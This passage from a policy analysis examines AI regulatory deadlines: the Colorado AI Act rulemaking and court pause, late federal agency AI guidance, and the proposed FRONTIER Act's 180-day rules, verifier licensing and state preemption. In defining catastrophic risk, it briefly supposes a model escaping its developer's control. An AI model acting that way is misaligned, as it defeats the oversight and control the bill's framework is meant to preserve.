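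Crenshaw also objected to the draft's test for when a tool influences a decision. Under the draft, the department may presume influence if the reviewer saw the tool's output about a person and then reached a result consistent with it. A firm can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the reviewer independently studied substantial information. Crenshaw argues that the presumption confuses agreement with causation, since a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool. That is true, but without some presumption a firm could avoid the law by having an employee approve every output. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules at the same stage. The test determines who is covered, but the legislature made rules on it optional, so Weiser could have met his deadline without writing any.

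The April court order affects enforcement more than any of this. If the state adopts its rules on 31 December 2026, xAI has until 28 January to file its request, and the court will then need time to hear both sides. The state cannot punish violations that occur earlier than two weeks after the ruling, so those in the first weeks and probably months of 2027 will go unpunished. Each week of delay in the rules can add another week without enforcement, which gives Colorado's firms roughly what the California Chamber failed to get from the appeals court. The order also does not provide for the possibility that xAI decides a law without the duty to prevent discrimination is no longer worth fighting. In that case, the two sides would have to ask the court to end the pause.

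If the rules are late, somebody could in principle ask a Colorado court to order the attorney general to issue them, because the statute now sets a date and uses the word "shall". It is hard to see who would, since consumers cannot sue under the law and firms benefit from the pause. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so the official who missed the deadline would also decide how strictly to treat firms that had no rules to follow. Goodwin, a law firm, predicts in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) that companies will rely on AI governance frameworks and standards to show that they took reasonable care, but nobody outside a company can yet penalise it for ignoring a framework.

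### Deadlines for the government's own use of AI

Federal AI deadlines have mostly applied to the government itself. In 2019 President Trump ordered agencies to promote American leadership in AI, and in December 2020 he ordered them to follow principles for trustworthy use and publicly list their uses of AI each year. That month Congress passed the AI in Government Act, which gave the White House budget office, OMB, 270 days to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. Each agency then had 180 days to publish a plan. The government's personnel office had 18 months to identify the skills that AI work requires.

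Lawrence, Cui and Ho, in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, tested how far agencies had carried out the two orders and the Act. They split the three texts into 45 requirements, searched public sources for evidence of each, and could verify fewer than 40%. They also looked for documents that individual agencies were required to produce, checking up to 220 agencies depending on the requirement. Nearly half had not published a list of their AI uses, including some that were demonstrably using machine learning. A 2022 white paper, an earlier version of the work, found that 88% of the agencies it examined had not published their required plans for regulating AI in the private sector.

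The method could overstate the failures, because an agency may have acted without announcing it. This problem does not affect the lists and plans, which agencies were required to publish. The white paper attributed the record to a "leadership vacuum" and a lack of capacity. Both explanations fit the facts, but OMB's delay in issuing guidance also explains part of the record, since agencies could not write plans to follow guidance that did not exist.

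OMB's guidance was due in September 2021 but came out on 28 March 2024, two and a half years late. President Biden had ordered OMB to produce it within 150 days, and OMB met that deadline on the last day. As with hearing aids and drones, a presidential order was effective after a statutory deadline had failed. The personnel office published its list of skills in July 2023, about a year late.

Agencies did better at following the later guidance, which told them to appoint chief AI officers and publish compliance plans. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) tracked both requirements. The largest departments had named their officers and published plans by the end of 2024. Agencies also reported more than 1,700 uses of AI that year, up from about 700 the year before, in yearly lists that Congress had by then required by statute.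 The Trump administration replaced the guidance in 2025 but kept the officers and the lists. According to the Atlantic Council, the current memos call for faster adoption of AI but still require risk management for high-impact systems.

Until 2024, each agency mostly set its own working rules for AI. The Defense Department adopted ethical principles in early 2020, and other agencies borrowed from GAO's accountability framework or from NIST, but many had no rules. The choice of rules affects the public as well as civil servants. Discussing AI in Medicare, the Federation of American Scientists argues that risk assessments and a way to challenge decisions help determine whether people see such systems as useful or as unaccountable gatekeepers.

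Nobody outside the government could realistically have enforced these deadlines. Executive orders normally include a clause saying that they create no rights a court can enforce, which leaves the President to discipline late agencies. The Act's 270-day deadline was a discrete duty that *Norton* allows courts to compel, but a plaintiff would have had to show a concrete injury from a missing internal memo. Someone wrongly denied a benefit by an agency's software could much more easily have challenged the denial itself.

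## The FRONTIER Act of 2026: a proposed 180-day deadline

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would regulate the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. It would give a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days from enactment to write the main rules.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). It replaced part of the Great American AI Act, a much broader discussion draft that the two had released in June. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed that draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

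The sponsors changed several provisions that matter for deadlines. The table draws on the bill, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and the *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) about the draft from Lori Trahan's office.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Federal rules | Commerce Department may write them | Three sets due in 180 days |
| Assessment by a licensed outside verifier | Large developers, within a year of enactment | Very large developers, within a year of the first licence |
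| Reports of serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| State laws displaced | Those that specifically regulate AI model development, for three years | Those on three subjects, with no end date |

The bill covers "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and sorts their developers by size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Larger developers have all the duties of smaller ones, plus some others.

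Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk", which roughly means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. For example, the model might help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control.

### Three sets of rules

Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue rules on:

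1. **Safety frameworks.** A safety framework is a developer's own account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The rules would set minimum requirements on subjects such as the level of risk that triggers extra precautions, the decision to release a model, and protection against theft.
2. **Independent verification organisations.** These private bodies would judge whether a very large developer's precautions are good enough. The rules would cover how they apply for a licence, how they stay independent of the AI industry, what an assessment must include and when they lose the licence.
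3. **Modifications.** These rules would define which changes to a model are "substantial", so that the developer must publish a new report on it. They would also define which changes to a framework are "material", so that the developer must publicly justify them.

The first set is probably the easiest, because state laws and the EU's code of practice already cover much of the same ground. The second, on licensing, is the hardest. Before licensing an organisation, the Under Secretary must find that every part of its plan is adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" in the models it assesses. The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, but there is no agreed way to measure either. If managers put feasible rules first, as Bertelli and Doherty argue, the licensing rules will come last.

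All three sets must go through the APA's ordinary procedure, which takes much longer than 180 days at its usual pace.

The Under Secretary might claim good cause and issue an interim final rule instead. The bill seems to allow this, because it requires rules "in accordance with section 553", the APA section containing the good cause exception. But 180 days falls between the deadlines that courts have accepted as good cause and those they have rejected.

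The Under Secretary also needs an office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that a single line in the definitions creates the post. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, but the bill sets no date for the appointment. It also authorises no money except fees to cover the cost of registering developers. California's privacy agency was late with its first rules after a similar start.

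### A hypothetical timeline

If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, which is optimistic, the three sets of rules would be due on 28 August 2027. Large developers would have to start meeting their main duties on 1 March 2028, giving them six months with the finished rules. If the bill became law later, these dates would shift by about the same amount.

If the Under Secretary took 460 days, as the OCC did for its stablecoin rule, the rules would come out on 3 June 2028, about three months after those duties began. If the rules were 386 days late, the average delay Gersen and O'Connell found, they would come out in mid-September 2028. Neither estimate includes the time needed to set up a new office.

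Some duties could start without the rules and others could not:

| Duty | Who has it | Start date | Could it start without the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new model | All frontier developers | 1 March 2027 | Yes |
| Report serious incidents to the Under Secretary | All frontier developers | When the reporting channel opens (due 28 August 2027) | Yes, but not without the channel |
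| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | 1 March 2028 | Yes |
| Hire an outside auditor | Large developers | 1 March 2028 | Yes |
| Register with the Under Secretary | Large developers | 1 March 2028 | Only if there is a form to file |
| Hire a licensed verifier | Very large developers | One year after the first licence | No |

The bill gives no start date for the reports on new models, so that duty would apply from enactment. Developers would have to judge for themselves which changes to an existing model were "substantial" until the Under Secretary defined the term.

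The framework duty could operate under the statute alone, because the statute lists what a framework must describe. But it mostly requires a company to describe how it handles each subject and does not set a standard for how well it must do so. The auditor, who needs no licence, would check only whether the company had followed its own framework. Without federal minimum requirements, a company with a weak framework could therefore pass its audit easily.

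The minimum requirements might be hard to enforce even if they were ready. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office (2026), frameworks would have to conform to them. But the section of the bill that creates the framework duty doesn't mention the requirements, and the penalties of up to $1 million a day are for violations of that section. A court might well read the two together, but adding a cross-reference would be simple.

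From 1 March 2028, the registration requirement would bar a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model unless it had a current disclosure statement, in a form the Under Secretary prescribes, and had paid a fee the Under Secretary sets. If the Under Secretary had set neither the form nor the fee, the text, read literally, would forbid the company to develop or operate frontier models. In practice, the Commerce Department would probably accept a letter or announce that it would not enforce the duty yet. The penalty is $10,000 a day, which a company of this size could easily pay.

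### Verifiers that nobody has licensed

The June draft would have required large developers to hire a licensed verifier within a year of enactment, even if nobody had a licence by then. The July bill fixes this by counting the time from when the Under Secretary first licenses an organisation that can take on a client. This also removes the pressure to finish the rules, because very large developers need no verifier until an organisation has a licence.

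If the licensing rules came out in June 2028 and the first organisation got its licence six months later, developers would have until December 2029 to hire a licensed organisation. That is nearly three years after enactment, and the first assessment report could take another six months. The delay could be far longer, as it has been with the FDA's standards for licensing drug wholesalers.

The bill's emergency powers would also be weaker without verifiers. From enactment, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. Federal officials would have no other way to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. Verifiers are supposed to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding such a risk. Without them, the warning would have to come from the company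 or the government's own testing.

### Preemption from the first day

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 already deal with frontier developers. All three laws call for safety frameworks, reports on new models and reports of serious incidents. California allows 15 days to report an incident, and the other two states allow 72 hours. Illinois also requires outside audits. The maximum penalties range from $1 million per violation in California to $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states. (When the Future of Privacy Forum compared the laws in June, Illinois's was awaiting the governor's signature. By late July Trahan's office was listing it with the other two as a statute.)

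The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, external auditing or incident reporting. Trahan's office says the target is the three state laws. The preemption clause has no start date of its own, so it would apply from enactment.

This would leave a gap even if the Under Secretary met every deadline. On the hypothetical timeline, the state duties would end on 1 March 2027, and no American law would require a safety framework until 1 March 2028. For the first 180 days, developers would have no federal channel for reporting incidents, although they would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours about any incident that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

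A state might argue that its existing law remains in force because the obligations in it are not "new". The sponsors clearly intend the opposite, but "new" could mean either "added after this Act" or "additional to this Act". Until a court decided, developers would not know whether they still had to comply with California's law.

State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal law, but only under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write. Because the bill sets no deadline for these regulations and does not say the Under Secretary "shall" write them, nobody could force the Under Secretary to do so. States could therefore lose their own laws at once and wait indefinitely to help enforce the federal one.

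The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing AI, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to *What They're Saying* from the Office of Lori Trahan. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation also objected to the preemption and criticised the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

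The sponsors want a single national standard to prevent a "patchwork" of state rules. This aim is reasonable but doesn't require immediate preemption. The three state laws are similar enough that obeying them for another year or two would burden developers little. Congress could end each state duty on the day the matching federal one begins.

### What would govern in the meantime

Developers would fall back on the frameworks they have already written. These describe the dangerous abilities a company tests for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish frameworks.

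A company can rewrite its framework at any time. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax some requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. But California now requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, and the state can penalise them if they don't. If the preemption clause displaced that requirement, the frameworks would become voluntary again for a year. Companies that sell in Europe would still have to comply with the EU AI Act.

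Federal testing is voluntary too. An executive order of June 2026 set up a way for certain developers to share models with the government before release, so that it can check them for national security and cybersecurity risks. The order also told several agencies to create a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with developers who volunteer, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. Government testing gives outsiders some information that frameworks don't, but companies can legally decline to take part.

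### If the rules were late

The bill has no fallback or extension if the rules are late, and it does not require the Under Secretary to explain a delay to Congress, as NHTSA must for drunk-driving technology. The closest provision is an annual GAO report on the market for verifiers. The first, due a year after enactment, would at least show whether anyone had a licence.

Someone would therefore have to sue. The bill sets a date for the three sets of rules and uses the word "shall", so a court could compel them under *Norton*. The best plaintiff would be an organisation that wants to become a licensed verifier and is losing business because it can't. Developers have less reason to sue, since most of the rules would add to their burdens.

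The choice of court might favour the plaintiff. The bill sends disputes over emergency orders to the federal courts in Washington but names no court for other disputes. A would-be verifier based in California could probably sue in that state over a missed deadline. Under the Ninth Circuit's strict reading, the judge would have to order the Under Secretary to act.

### The bill's prospects

The bill, H.R. 9925, is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). In August Suhas Subramanyam, one of its Democratic sponsors, pushed for the committee to amend and vote on it in September. He also wanted to add language on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but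 none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends that month, so its supporters would have to reintroduce it. Trahan's party will then decide which bills advance, but President Trump would still have to sign any that pass. The new majority may be less willing to override state law, since California, New York and Illinois all have Democratic governments. An earlier attempt at broad preemption failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

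Rival proposals would leave less to a new regulator or impose stricter requirements. A separate bill from the House Science Committee would create a centre within the federal standards agency, NIST, within 60 days to measure AI risks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined a stricter plan in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Congress could write that waiting period directly into a statute, but someone would have to define "much stronger", a problem similar to defining a "substantial" modification.

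### Short deadlines, longer ones or none

The main argument for 180 days is that AI changes too quickly for ordinary rulemaking. Developers release several new models in the time an ordinary rulemaking takes, so a rule that takes three years may cover models nobody uses any more. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said that the "window to get AI policy right is closing". Early mistakes would also be easier to fix than usual, because the Under Secretary would have to review the framework rules every year.

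This argument is strongest for the framework and modification rules, which are fairly short and can build on state laws. It is weaker for the licensing rules. Rushed rules could let organisations with poor methods get licences, and the bill would protect those organisations from almost all lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. A deadline of a year or 18 months would be more realistic for the licensing rules. Assessments would start later, but they would also be delayed if the Under Secretary missed a 180-day deadline.

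The June draft had no such deadline and only authorised Commerce to write rules. Some supporters of the July bill are sceptical of detailed rules. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, said that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued that verifiers, unlike fixed rules, can adapt. They may be right about testing methods, which change quickly, but the verifiers cannot start work until the Under Secretary has written the licensing rules. Without a deadline, an Under Secretary who opposed the law could leave them unwritten.
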